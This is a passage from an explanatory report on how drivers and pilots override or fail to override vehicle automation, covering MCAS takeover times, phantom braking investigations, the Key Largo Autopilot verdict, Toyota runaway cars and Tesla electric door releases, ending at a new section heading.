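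An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control at 70 miles an hour. The median response time was about 4.6 seconds when the drivers had nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when they were reading. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 140 meters in 4.6 seconds and 800 meters in 26.

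These drivers were in no danger and could take their time, so many of them would probably have responded faster in an emergency. Still, the result shows that a few people's response times can be far from the typical time, even when the car clearly asks them to take over. Drivers don't get that request when they have to notice a fault themselves.

Drivers also take longer to regain control than to start steering. Merat, Jamson, Lai and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off before they were steering steadily again. A takeover time of three seconds doesn't include that recovery, just as a pilot's time to reach the cutout switches doesn't include the work of getting back into trim.

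Some rules for cars allow for a driver who does not respond. Under United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a car that asks its driver to take over must normally allow at least ten seconds before it begins to stop itself. Ten seconds would be too short for the slowest drivers in the Eriksson and Stanton experiment, but the car can stop without them. The original MCAS had no equivalent fallback, and if the pilots did not respond in time, it left the aircraft out of trim.

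### Should trained crews have coped?

Pilots of the 737 memorize the runaway stabilizer drill, and the crew of flight 302 had received a specific warning. According to Fortune (2020), Ethiopian Airlines added the FAA's emergency directive to its manuals, and a senior pilot emailed the crews to repeat the warning within two days of Boeing's notice. Three of the four pilots on the two flights that crashed had flown the 737 for thousands of hours, while the first officer of flight 302 had flown it for 207.

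It is reasonable to expect a trained crew to do better than an untrained one. The crew of flight 302 used the cutout switches, while the Lion Air crew that crashed, who had not been told about MCAS, never did. Training and information probably helped the crew of flight 302, but their response still took far longer than four seconds, and the training did not ensure that they trimmed the aircraft before using the switches.

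Experienced crews at other airlines also had trouble, even after both crashes had been in the news for months. In December 2019, pilots from Southwest, American, United and Aeromexico flew trials in Boeing's engineering simulator, The Air Current reported. Some did not follow the checklists, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Fought Lion Air On Proposed MAX Simulator Training Requirement*. On January 7, 2020, Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. The pilots in the trials had far more reason to expect an MCAS fault than the crews that crashed, so it is hard to blame their mistakes on one airline's training.

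The objection also leaves out that Boeing's more favorable estimate depended on pilots knowing about the system and having trained on it, as the engineer's 2012 question specified. On March 30, 2016, a few hours after managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the agency eventually agreed. That left pilots with only the general drill for a runaway stabilizer.

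Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong, CBS News reported.

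## Can a driver overrule unwanted braking or steering?

A driver whose car brakes for a shadow has an easier task than the crew of flight 302 had, because once the braking stops, the driver only has to regain speed. The American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), counted about 25,900 reports of unwanted slowing in Teslas and identified no collisions. Drivers who complained had typically pressed the accelerator to stop the slowing.

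If one push of the foot overrides automatic braking, a driver can easily cancel correct braking by mistake, perhaps without noticing.

### How the software recognizes an override

A car's software infers what the driver intends from sensors in the pedals and the steering column. For automatic braking, the main signal is the position of the accelerator. The software treats a press as an override if the pedal goes down far enough or fast enough. The clearest example is a kick-down, in which the driver pushes the pedal to the floor, which also signals a shift to a lower gear in a car with an automatic transmission.

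The same pedal position can mean different things, depending on where the driver's foot was before. While adaptive cruise control is on, the foot is normally off the accelerator, so any firm press is a new instruction. Automatic emergency braking often has to act while the driver is holding the accelerator down to keep up speed. If a held pedal counted as an override, the system would not protect the inattentive drivers it is meant for. The software therefore needs another sign, such as a deeper press, and a driver facing phantom braking has to give it quickly.

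The driver and the lane-keeping motor turn the same steering column, and a sensor measures the torque, or twisting force, that the driver applies. Lane keeping gives way when that torque passes a threshold. If the threshold is too low, a bump in the road or a hand resting on the wheel can interrupt lane keeping, and if it is too high, the driver has to push hard against the motor.

### What the rules require

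Europe, Japan and many other countries apply United Nations vehicle regulations. Regulation 152 covers automatic emergency braking in cars and vans. In the text that MarkLines reproduces, the driver can override the system at any time "through a conscious action", such as steering or an accelerator kick-down. Regulation 131, the equivalent for trucks and buses, has the same wording in the EUR-Lex text, and India has adopted it in ICAT's *AIS 185* (2026).

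Regulation 152 does not specify how far the pedal must travel. Manufacturers choose which driver actions cancel the braking and list them for the testers who approve the car. A press that works in one car may therefore do nothing in another, and most drivers will find out what works in theirs only when the car first brakes for no reason.

UN Regulation 79 covers steering. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which publishes these regulations, circulated a proposal in 2004 under which a driver could always override steering assistance by deliberate action, for instance to avoid an unexpected object (UNECE (2004)). A later UNECE amendment covers emergency steering, in which the car steers itself to avoid a collision. It limits the force needed to override the system to 50 newtons at the wheel, or about 11 pounds, which is a small fraction of the force the crew of flight 302 had to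 pull with.

Carmakers and suppliers tested that limit on a bench. The *OICA-CLEPA bench study*, summarized on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that all the participants found 50 newtons easy to handle and suitable for every category of automatic steering. The study shows only that people can move the control in a calm demonstration. But 50 newtons is far below what most adults can manage even with one hand, so strength is unlikely to be the obstacle it was with the trim wheel.

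The American standard, FMVSS 127, requires all new light vehicles to have a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that responds to vehicles and pedestrians. It sets no pedal position or steering force for an override, but it does limit false braking in two test scenes. When a car drives over a steel plate in the road or between two parked cars, the system may add no more than about 2.5 m/s² to the driver's own braking.

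| Rule | What it says about overriding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 152 | The driver can override at any time by a conscious action | In force; countries are still proposing amendments |
| UN Regulation 79 | For emergency steering, no more than 50 newtons at the wheel | In force; UNECE has amended it several times since 2018 |
| FMVSS 127 | No override threshold; limits false braking in two tests | Adopted in 2024, with compliance due in September 2029, but under challenge |

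False braking is still under discussion for Regulation 152. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* lists among the proposals a paper on false activation and driver intervention that France submitted in September 2025. Some newer systems that steer the car while the driver supervises, and keep steering without further commands, now fall under UN Regulation 171 instead of Regulation 79. In June 2025, a UN working party considered a British proposal to make that division stricter, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025).

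The American rule is the least certain of the three. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) kept the 2029 deadline and gave small manufacturers another year. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that the lawsuit and a regulatory freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would take effect.

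### Phantom braking in Teslas and Hondas

NHTSA's defect investigations are the best public evidence on whether pressing the accelerator overrides unwanted braking in ordinary traffic. The agency opened separate investigations into Tesla and Honda in February 2022, and a second into Honda in 2024.

| Cars | Number of cars | Reports, without duplicates | Alleged crashes | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
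| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | About 25,900 | 0 | Closed in June 2026, with no action required of Tesla |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | Upgraded to an engineering analysis in April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | Upgraded to an engineering analysis in January 2025 |

The Tesla complaints concerned adaptive cruise control, Autopilot (Tesla's driver assistance package) and Full Self-Driving, its more advanced version. NHTSA did not include emergency braking, which was a separate system. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes the typical complaint as a loss of 10 to 20 miles an hour over one to three seconds at highway speed. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely.

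Complaints to the agency rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 when the investigation opened. Some of Tesla's data were consistent with a link to its mid-2021 switch from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla changed the software in February and March 2022, and the agency recorded only 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said this did not mean it had found that there was no defect.

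This is good evidence that the accelerator works against unwanted cruise control braking. If even one in a thousand of these events had led to a crash, about 26 of the reports would have involved one. People are also more likely to report a crash than a scare, although a driver hit from behind may not have blamed their own car's software.

The Honda evidence is less reassuring. Hondas drew about one report per thousand cars, compared with about 37 per thousand for Teslas, yet owners and other sources linked 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents to the first group of Hondas. Nobody has established that false braking caused all of them, and the two companies may collect reports differently. Still, the gap is consistent with the difference between the functions, since Honda's cases involved emergency braking, which can brake harder than cruise control and may act while the driver's foot is already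 on the accelerator.

Unwanted braking is even harder to override at low speed because the car stops sooner. vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11604197* (2024) reproduces a complaint from the owner of a 2020 Accord that was traveling at about 20 miles an hour with nothing ahead. The owner said an orange warning came on, and an instant later the car braked to a complete stop. If the car slowed at 5 m/s², it would have stopped in 1.8 seconds, before a driver who needed two seconds to understand the problem could override the braking.

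In *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024), NHTSA required Honda to list every condition that overrides the braking, with its minimum threshold and duration, and asked whether the driver must first fully release the accelerator. If so, a driver already pressing the pedal might push harder and get no result, and would have to lift the foot while the car was braking, which few drivers would do by instinct. American Honda filed much of its reply, including its incident data, as confidential.

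Honda told NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits. According to NHTSA's *EA24002 Open Resume*, many owners replied in effect that dealers could not reproduce the fault or had called it normal. Neither engineering analysis appears to have led to a recall or been closed so far.

*Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial* reports that a jury sided with Honda in a class action over unwanted braking in CR-Vs and Accords. Honda argued that an imperfect system can still prevent rear-end collisions, that its manuals listed the limits, and that owners could turn the automatic braking off with a button. The verdict gives little evidence about whether drivers can override the braking by pressing the accelerator.

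### Unwanted braking at 110 km/h

The danger of unwanted braking depends on the car behind. Suppose a car traveling at 110 km/h brakes at 5 m/s² for no reason, and its driver presses the accelerator after 1.5 seconds. By then the car has lost 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 m/s, or 27 km/h, and slowed to 83 km/h. That slowdown is within the range of the Tesla complaints.

A car following one second behind starts with a gap of 30.6 meters. After 1.5 seconds the gap has shrunk by 5.6 meters, and the second car is closing at 27 km/h. If the first car holds its new speed and the driver behind does nothing, they collide 3.3 seconds later. If the driver behind starts braking at the same 5 m/s² after 1.5 seconds, the total loss of distance follows a simple rule:

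gap lost = braking × time until the override × reaction time of the driver behind

Here that is 5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 11 meters, which leaves 19 meters. In the table, the driver behind stays the same and the time the first driver takes changes.

| Override after, seconds | Speed lost, km/h | Gap left if the second car was one second behind, meters | Gap left if it was half a second behind, meters |
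|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| 3 | 54 | 8 | Collision |
| 4 | 72 | Less than 1 | Collision |
| No override | 110 | Collision | Collision |

If the car behind follows at a one-second gap, the first driver has about four seconds to override. A half-second gap leaves about two, and many drivers in takeover experiments needed longer than that. The time shrinks in the same proportion when the driver behind is distracted and reacts more slowly, so with a one-second gap and a three-second reaction, the first driver again has only about two seconds.

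The calculation assumes that both cars brake equally well and that the first car only stops slowing. The second car needs less following distance if the first driver speeds up again or the second driver brakes harder. Even so, phantom braking can be harmless thousands of times and then cause a crash, because the outcome depends on a following distance that the first driver does not control. The owner of a 2021 Accord that braked at the shadow of a bridge reported a near miss of this kind in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11721817* (2026).

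### What stays on afterwards

An override usually cancels only one of the functions that are running. Many cars combine lane steering with adaptive cruise control, and the driver may think of the pair as a single system. The exact behavior varies by model, but a common arrangement is this:

| What the driver does | What gives way | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the wheel firmly | Lane steering, briefly or until the driver switches it on again | Cruise control, including its acceleration back to the set speed |
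| Presses the accelerator | Cruise control's braking, while the pedal is down | Lane steering |
| Presses the brake | Cruise control | In some cars, lane steering |

Overriding the steering can leave cruise control on. If a driver following a slow truck steers around debris, the truck is no longer in front, so cruise control accelerates toward its set speed while the driver is still swerving. This feels like a new fault to a driver who believes that turning the wheel switched everything off. The driver has to notice the acceleration, understand it and brake, which is a second override immediately after the first.

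The reverse mistake is more dangerous. A driver who presses the accelerator to go a little faster can feel the car still steering and conclude that it will also brake for hazards ahead. Cruise control may not brake for anything while the pedal is pressed. Some cars show a message about this on the display, but the driver who most needs it may not be looking there.

There are good reasons for partial overrides. A driver who speeds up to pass a truck would not want the steering to drop out, and if a touch of the wheel switched off everything, the car would slow unexpectedly in traffic. But drivers may think an override has switched off more than it has, which is the opposite of the problem with the original MAX cutout, which switched off too much.

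### Key Largo

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home in a 2019 Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged. On a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

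McGee was pressing the accelerator. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which business groups filed in support of Tesla, this overrode the car's safety features. In that sense the override worked as designed, since pressing the pedal stopped the automation from slowing the car. But the pedal sensor could not detect whether McGee meant to cancel the car's protection or only to go faster. He was not watching the road, so he cannot have judged that braking was unnecessary.

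Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, and the case went to trial in Miami in the summer of 2025. Until then, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla had faced no significant finding of liability in a litigated Autopilot case. In August the jury found the company 33 percent responsible.

The plaintiffs named three things that the car lacked:

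- a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

The business groups replied that none of these was standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by the knowledge of its time. They also argued that a consumer who is steering and accelerating would not expect the car to take back control, and that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more phantom braking and rear-end collisions.

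The argument for letting drivers override the car is strongest against the third feature. Stopping from 62 miles an hour at 5 m/s² takes 77 meters and 5.5 seconds, so the car would have had to start braking at least 77 meters before a vehicle parked beyond a junction. It would also have had to brake while the driver was pressing the accelerator, and pressing the accelerator is how drivers kept Tesla's phantom braking from doing harm. One possible compromise is to let a kick-down cancel emergency braking but not a steady press. It is uncertain whether that would have stopped the car in time at Key Largo.

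The argument is much weaker against the other two features. A block by road type would have acted before McGee set off down that road on Autopilot, and a camera could have warned him when he looked down. Neither would have needed to override his use of the accelerator. Whether Autopilot caused the crash is still open to question, since a driver without it might also have reached for a dropped phone. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* says Tesla's marketing led McGee to trust Autopilot to prevent a crash. The jury's decision to split the blame and assign most of it to the driver is a reasonable reading of these facts.

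### The rulings since the verdict

The jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million, including about $43 million for Tesla's share, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla says a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce its total to $172 million. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the plaintiffs say the multiple applies to all the compensatory damages. That would put the limit at about $387 million, and the full $243 million would stand.

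Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Claims Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, arguing that excessive awards deter useful innovation. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

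Electrek also reports that in October 2025 the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Disputes over an override depend on such records, which the manufacturer usually holds, because a witness cannot see how far the driver pressed a pedal or which functions were running.

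### The wrong pedal

McGee pressed the pedal he meant to press, but in pedal confusion, a driver who wants to brake presses the accelerator instead. When the car speeds up, the driver thinks the brakes have failed and pushes harder, until the car hits something. A stuck accelerator can feel the same to the driver, but the fault is in the car.

If a car treats pressing the accelerator to the floor as an override, a driver who hits the wrong pedal while trying to stop can override the system by mistake. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported in July 2026 on a Model 3 that had crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. A full press looks the same in the data whether the driver meant to accelerate or brake.

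Some drivers who report unintended acceleration blame the car. EVXL's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Unintended Acceleration Petition, Finds No Evidence of a Defect* (2026) reports that in 2026 NHTSA denied a petition on the problem covering 2.2 million Teslas, because it found no evidence that justified a defect investigation. The petitioner had pointed to the interlock, used in automatic cars since the 1980s, that makes the driver press the brake before shifting out of park. He objected that a Tesla driver can select reverse, wait for the car to stop by itself and then back up without touching the brake. This worry is plausible, since drivers who rarely use the brake get less practice in finding it, but it is not evidence that Tesla drivers confuse the pedals more often.

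Regulators have begun to let cars override the accelerator pedal. UN Regulation 175, in force since 2025, covers acceleration control for pedal error. In the test, a stationary car has an obstacle about a meter ahead. When someone presses the accelerator to the floor, the car must limit its power enough to avoid the obstacle or hit it more slowly. Japan, where crashes by older drivers had made pedal confusion a public issue, will require such systems on new cars with automatic transmissions from September 2028, and on imports later.

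This reverses the usual rule, but only where the driver's intention is fairly easy to guess. Hardly anyone wants to accelerate at full power from a standstill into a wall, and if the software is wrong, the car just moves off slowly. At highway speed, a driver might press the pedal just as hard to override phantom braking or get away from a truck closing in from behind, and a car that ignored the press could cause a crash. A system built only to pass the Regulation 175 test would have made no difference at Key Largo.

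The boundary may move, because in September 2025 Germany suggested that the UN working party look at emergency braking and pedal-error control together, and several delegations responded positively, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025). If the car is to keep braking against a floored accelerator at higher speeds, its software will need another way to recognize a driver who is aware of the road and accelerating on purpose. Steering is one candidate, because Regulation 152 already accepts it as a conscious action and mixing up the pedals does not in itself turn the wheel, although a frightened driver may also swerve.

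## Why do car occupants fail to work the emergency backup?

A driver whose car brakes for a shadow can override it with a pedal already underfoot. When the accelerator itself jams, or a crash cuts the power to electric door latches, the people in the car need a backup that they may never have touched. People have died in both situations in cars that had such a backup.

### The Saylor crash

On August 28, 2009, Mark Saylor, a California Highway Patrol officer, was driving three members of his family near San Diego in a 2009 Lexus ES 350 that a dealer had lent him. The accelerator jammed open, the car reached extremely high speeds, and all four died when it crashed.

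NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) traces the crash to a loose all-weather floor mat. The mat was meant for another Lexus, the RX, and was too long for the ES 350. Investigators found the pedal fused to it, apparently by the heat of the fire. Three days earlier, the mat had trapped the pedal while another customer was driving the same car, but he had worked the pedal free.

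Saylor could also have stopped the car by shifting into neutral or switching off the engine. The ES 350 had a power button instead of a key, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fatal Toyota crash detailed*, a driver had to hold it for three seconds to stop the engine while the car was moving. Nothing on the dashboard explained this. At 100 miles an hour, a car covers about 134 meters in three seconds. A driver who pressed the button briefly and got no response could reasonably conclude that it didn't work.

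The delay keeps a stray knock on the button from stopping the engine in traffic. But it also means that drivers must use the button one way every day and another way in an emergency, and only the everyday way becomes a habit.

The damage to the brakes shows that Saylor braked long and hard, but it is unclear whether he also tried the button or neutral. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota's runaway-car worries may not stop at floor mats* notes that he had been a highway patrol officer for 19 years and was trained in emergency and high-speed driving. He probably knew better than most drivers how to handle a runaway car, but he was in a borrowed one with an unfamiliar way of stopping the engine.

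NHTSA had already investigated floor mats in the ES 350 and the Toyota Camry in 2007, and by the time it closed the case it had counted 49 complaints, 10 crashes and one death. Drivers typically reported that they pressed the accelerator to speed up and the car kept going at full power after they lifted their foot. Some incidents lasted several minutes and several miles, apparently because the drivers did not know how to use the power button or shift into neutral at speed.

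Toyota recalled the mats in 2007 and sent owners and dealers instructions for dealing with a trapped pedal. Those instructions could do little for someone driving a loan car. After the San Diego crash, NHTSA decided that recalling mats and educating drivers was not enough and pressed Toyota to change the pedals.

Other drivers did manage to stop, so the backup could work for a driver who thought of it in time. *Lexus RX Floor Mat Recall*, by Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy critical of NHTSA, quotes a complaint about a 2010 RX 350 that sped up from 70 to 80 miles an hour on cruise control. The driver shifted into neutral, used the power button and steered into the emergency lane, with the brakes smoking.

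### Why the brakes weakened

A car's brakes can normally hold back its engine. In tests, NHTSA found that the brakes on the Toyotas it examined could overcome even a fully open throttle, as long as they still had power assistance. With the throttle stuck open, a driver can lose that assistance by pressing the brake pedal a few times.

In most gasoline cars of that period, a vacuum booster used vacuum from the engine to multiply the force of the driver's foot on the brake pedal. When the throttle is nearly closed, the pistons draw air through a small gap, so the pressure in the intake manifold, the passage behind the throttle, drops well below that of the outside air. The booster uses this difference in pressure to help apply the brakes. When the throttle is wide open, air flows in freely and there is little vacuum in the manifold.

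The booster holds a reserve, so the first press still gets full assistance. Releasing the pedal and pressing it again uses up some of the reserve, and the engine can't refill it while the throttle stays open. NHTSA says the reserve is gone after the first few presses. Pumping the pedal, a natural reaction to brakes that seem too weak, therefore makes them weaker. One hard press, held until the car stops, works better.

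The brakes can also overheat. Just to hold an ES 350 at a steady speed against its 272-horsepower engine at full power, they would have to absorb most of the engine's roughly 200 kilowatts. A loaded car weighing 1,900 kilograms has about 890 kilojoules of kinetic energy at 110 km/h, so roughly every five seconds the brakes would take in as much heat as in a complete stop from that speed. Overheated brakes grip less, an effect called brake fade.

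In NHTSA's *Vehicle and Incident Site Inspection*, an inspector tested a damaged ES 350 that had run away in an earlier incident. The inspector held the accelerator to the floor and pressed the brake with the left foot. In this test, 40 to 60 pounds of force on the brake pedal is usually enough to keep a car from moving. The damaged car still moved when the inspector pressed the brake with well over 100 pounds of force.

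That test began with the car at rest and probably with the booster's reserve intact, so it mainly shows the effect of heat damage. A driver on a highway who had also used up the vacuum by pumping the brakes would have been worse off. Saylor's best chance of stopping with the brakes was therefore at the start, when he had the least reason to think he needed full force.

### The search for an electronic fault

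By early 2010, Toyota had recalled more than seven million cars for trapped or sticking pedals. Many people instead suspected a hidden fault in the electronic throttles of Toyota's newer cars, in which a computer reads the pedal's position and opens the throttle without a cable. Such a fault might open the throttle by itself. Congress held hearings, and NHTSA asked NASA to look for one.

NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) found no electronic cause for the large throttle openings that drivers had reported. Two sensors in the pedal send separate signals, and if the computer detects a fault in them, it limits the engine's power. NASA confirmed that two faults could in theory go undetected and open the throttle, but only if they had precise electrical values and occurred in the right order.

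NHTSA argued that if faults the computer missed were happening on the road, many more cars would have had similar faults that it caught. NHTSA found only about 14 pedal-related trouble codes per 100,000 Camrys in Toyota's warranty records. This is a good argument, but it cannot exclude a very rare fault. NASA said that failing to find proof did not mean an electronic failure could not occur, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*. Safety Research & Strategies objects that NHTSA accepted floor mats as the explanation when Toyota or a dealer offered it, even when it did not fit the driver's account.

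The complaints came from two different kinds of event. Most described a car that was parked or barely moving and suddenly surged, often with brakes that seemed useless. NHTSA concluded that the driver had usually pressed the wrong pedal, a mistake drivers still make in current cars. When its inspectors read the data recorders of Toyotas that had crashed in 2010, they found that in almost every case the driver had been pressing the accelerator and had braked only in the last second or so, if at all. The exception was a pedal trapped by a mat.

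The long runaways at high speed were much rarer and more dangerous, and NHTSA attributed them mostly to trapped pedals. It received 75 complaints about fatal incidents, covering 93 deaths, and traced only one, the Saylor crash, to the car. It also knew of one fatal crash, caused by a trapped pedal, that had drawn no complaint. Of the 75 complaints, 64 arrived after the October 2009 recall drew wide attention to the problem, some of them years after the crash. The 93 deaths are therefore a poor measure of how often cars ran away.

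A driver has the same controls for overruling the car whether a floor mat or a computer is holding the throttle open, so the cause matters less here than it did in court or in Congress.

### Letting the brake overrule the accelerator

NHTSA favored a brake override system as the remedy. When the software detects that the driver is pressing the brake while the accelerator is down, it returns the engine to idle, which also lets the engine produce vacuum again. NASA called it "a broad overarching defense" against unintended engine power, since it works whatever opened the throttle, as long as the brake signal and the software work.

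The override's other advantage is that the driver has nothing to learn. Someone in a runaway car will brake anyway, and with the override they don't need to remember to shift into neutral or hold down a button.

A brake override does not help a driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake, because the driver is not pressing the brake to trigger it. Switching off the engine or shifting into neutral would still help.

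At NHTSA's urging, Toyota added the software to the recalled models with keyless ignition, but not to those with a traditional key. The agency reasoned that a keyless system can prolong a runaway if the driver can't work out how to stop the engine. In February 2011, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that NHTSA was considering new rules on brake override and keyless ignition, which it would propose by the end of that year.

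### Doors that need electricity

An ordinary car door handle pulls the latch open through a rod or cable, but many electric cars have replaced the handle with a button that triggers a motor. On a Tesla, the latches depend on a low-voltage battery. If that battery runs down or a crash cuts the power, the button stops working and occupants need a separate mechanical release.

The location of that release depends on the model and the seat. According to NHTSA, the front doors of the 2022 Model 3 have a lever just ahead of the window switches, which the person pulls up. The lever has no label in the owner's manual's illustration. The rear doors have no mechanical release. The manual describes the front lever but tells drivers to use it only when the car has no power or when otherwise necessary, so an owner who follows that advice will never have practiced with it.

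In a head-on collision, the electronic controls in Kevin Clouse's 2022 Tesla Model 3 failed and the car caught fire. He could not find the manual release, so he climbed into the back and got out through a rear window (Kovac, 2026, *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules*).

Clouse petitioned NHTSA to open a defect investigation, and the agency refused in July 2026. It had found one complaint of this kind among about 179,000 cars, and that complaint was about Clouse's own car. It also noted that the federal standard for door latches does not specify where an emergency release must be or how it must be labeled.

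Having only one complaint is weak evidence that the release is easy to find, because owners rarely learn that they can't find it until a crash cuts the power, and some of them then die. *Tesla recalls 3 million EVs in China over door handle safety* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) gives Bloomberg's count of at least 15 deaths in a dozen incidents in which a Tesla crashed and burned and either the occupants or rescuers could not open the doors. In several cases, people survived the impact and then died or were seriously injured in the fire. It is unclear how many of the 15 would have lived if the doors had opened, but the problem is much larger than NHTSA's complaint file suggests.

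Rescuers have a separate problem, because the mechanical release is inside the car. In September 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 174,000 Model Y cars from 2021 after owners complained that the outside handles had stopped working. Typically, a parent had just put a child in the back seat or was about to take one out, and the doors would not open. Of the first nine owners to complain, four had broken a window, and none reported a warning that the battery was low. A small child may be unable to reach or work the inside release, even if the parent outside knows where it is.

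Tesla's manual describes how to open the doors from outside by connecting another 12-volt supply to two points on the car's exterior. That is reasonable when the car won't start in a garage, but with a child inside on a hot day, breaking the window is quicker.

NHTSA had 16 reports by October 2025. Its *Information Request ID PE25010-01* (2025) asked Tesla for any human factors studies of the doors and for its plan for removing trapped occupants when the battery is low. The investigation was still open in August 2026.

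### China's recall and its new standard

China has moved faster. On August 21, 2026, its market regulator announced that Tesla and eight other carmakers would recall about 4.27 million cars because occupants might not be able to find or work the emergency releases. Tesla accounted for nearly three million of them, and Xiaomi, the next largest, recalled about 390,000 SU7 sedans. Chinese state media had reported in October 2025 that the driver of an SU7 died in a fire after passers-by could not open the doors, according to The National's *Tesla begins record vehicle recall in China over hidden door handles* (2026).

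Tesla told the regulator that its mechanical releases might be hard to identify after a severe collision and a loss of electrical power. Leapmotor, which recalled about 371,000 cars, stressed that its fix involved only a warning label and window-control software. Xiaomi had nothing to add to the regulator's notice, and Geely and Xpeng declined to comment.

Tesla's remedy is similar to Leapmotor's. The company will add labels showing where the releases are and update the software to lower the windows automatically after a crash. Lowering the windows is the better measure because it gives occupants a way out without having to find anything, and it gives rescuers a way in. But the window motors need electricity too, so the software has to act before the power fails. Labels help only people who can see them, and they don't help at doors that have no release.

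China's stricter door handle standard for new cars takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Mandatory Standard for Auto Door Handles Released with Comprehensive Details*. Doors must open mechanically from both the inside and the outside (Michigan Public, 2026). Newly approved models must comply by January 1, 2028, and models already approved by a year later, according to China Daily's *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard* (2026).

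The United States has no equivalent. When NHTSA refused Clouse's petition, it granted another, from a Silicon Valley engineer, that asked it to require an obvious mechanical way out of every car. Granting the petition only begins the process, and NHTSA has not committed to a rule. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety told Kovac that some vehicle-safety rules have taken up to 15 years. A House committee advanced a bill in May 2026 that would force the agency to act, but by late July neither chamber had passed it. As of August, no carmaker had told NHTSA of plans for a similar recall in the United States.

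### Backups that nobody practices

The backups for a jammed accelerator and a failed door latch are hard to use for much the same reasons, though the faults are unrelated.

| Backup | What people do in normal use | What the emergency requires | What makes it harder at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power button on the 2009 ES 350 | Use it with the car parked | Hold it for three seconds | The car is speeding, and the driver is steering through traffic |
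| Brakes against an open throttle | Press gently, and again if needed | Press once, very hard, and keep pressing | Every extra press uses up vacuum, and the brakes overheat |
| Front door release on the 2022 Model 3 | Never touch it | Find a lever by the window switches and pull it up | Injury, smoke or darkness, and the habit of pressing the button |
| Outside doors of the 2021 Model Y | Use the electric handle | Connect a 12-volt supply at two points | A child or an injured person is inside |

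Ordinary driving gives people no practice with these methods and sometimes gets them used to the wrong one. Drivers learn to stop the engine by pressing a button, and passengers learn to open the door the same way, so both will probably keep pressing the button when it fails. Even 737 pilots, who practice emergencies in a simulator, had trouble with the stiff trim wheel. Car owners rarely get such training, and passengers and borrowers may not have seen the manual.

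The release is also in different places in different models, so a driver who has learned where it is in one car may look in the wrong place in another. The brake pedal, by contrast, is in the same place in every car.

The better remedies build the backup into something people already do, as brake override does for a stuck throttle. For doors, a critic quoted in Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls 3 Million EVs in China Over Door Handle Safety* (2026) argues that one handle should work both the electronic and the mechanical release, and that labels will be far less effective. With a combined handle, a passenger in a car without power would get out without needing to know that the backup existed.

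A single handle is harder to justify in the back seat, where a small child could pull it on the highway. Ordinary cars have a child lock that disables the inside handle but leaves the outside one working. This is safe only if the outside handle opens the door without power. China's standard will require that, and the American bill would require some way for rescuers to get in.

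## Why do drivers switch assistance off, and what does that cost?

Drivers who dislike an assistance function can switch it off in a menu instead of overriding it each time. The effect on safety depends on how many drivers do this and how many crashes the function prevents when on.

### How many drivers leave it on

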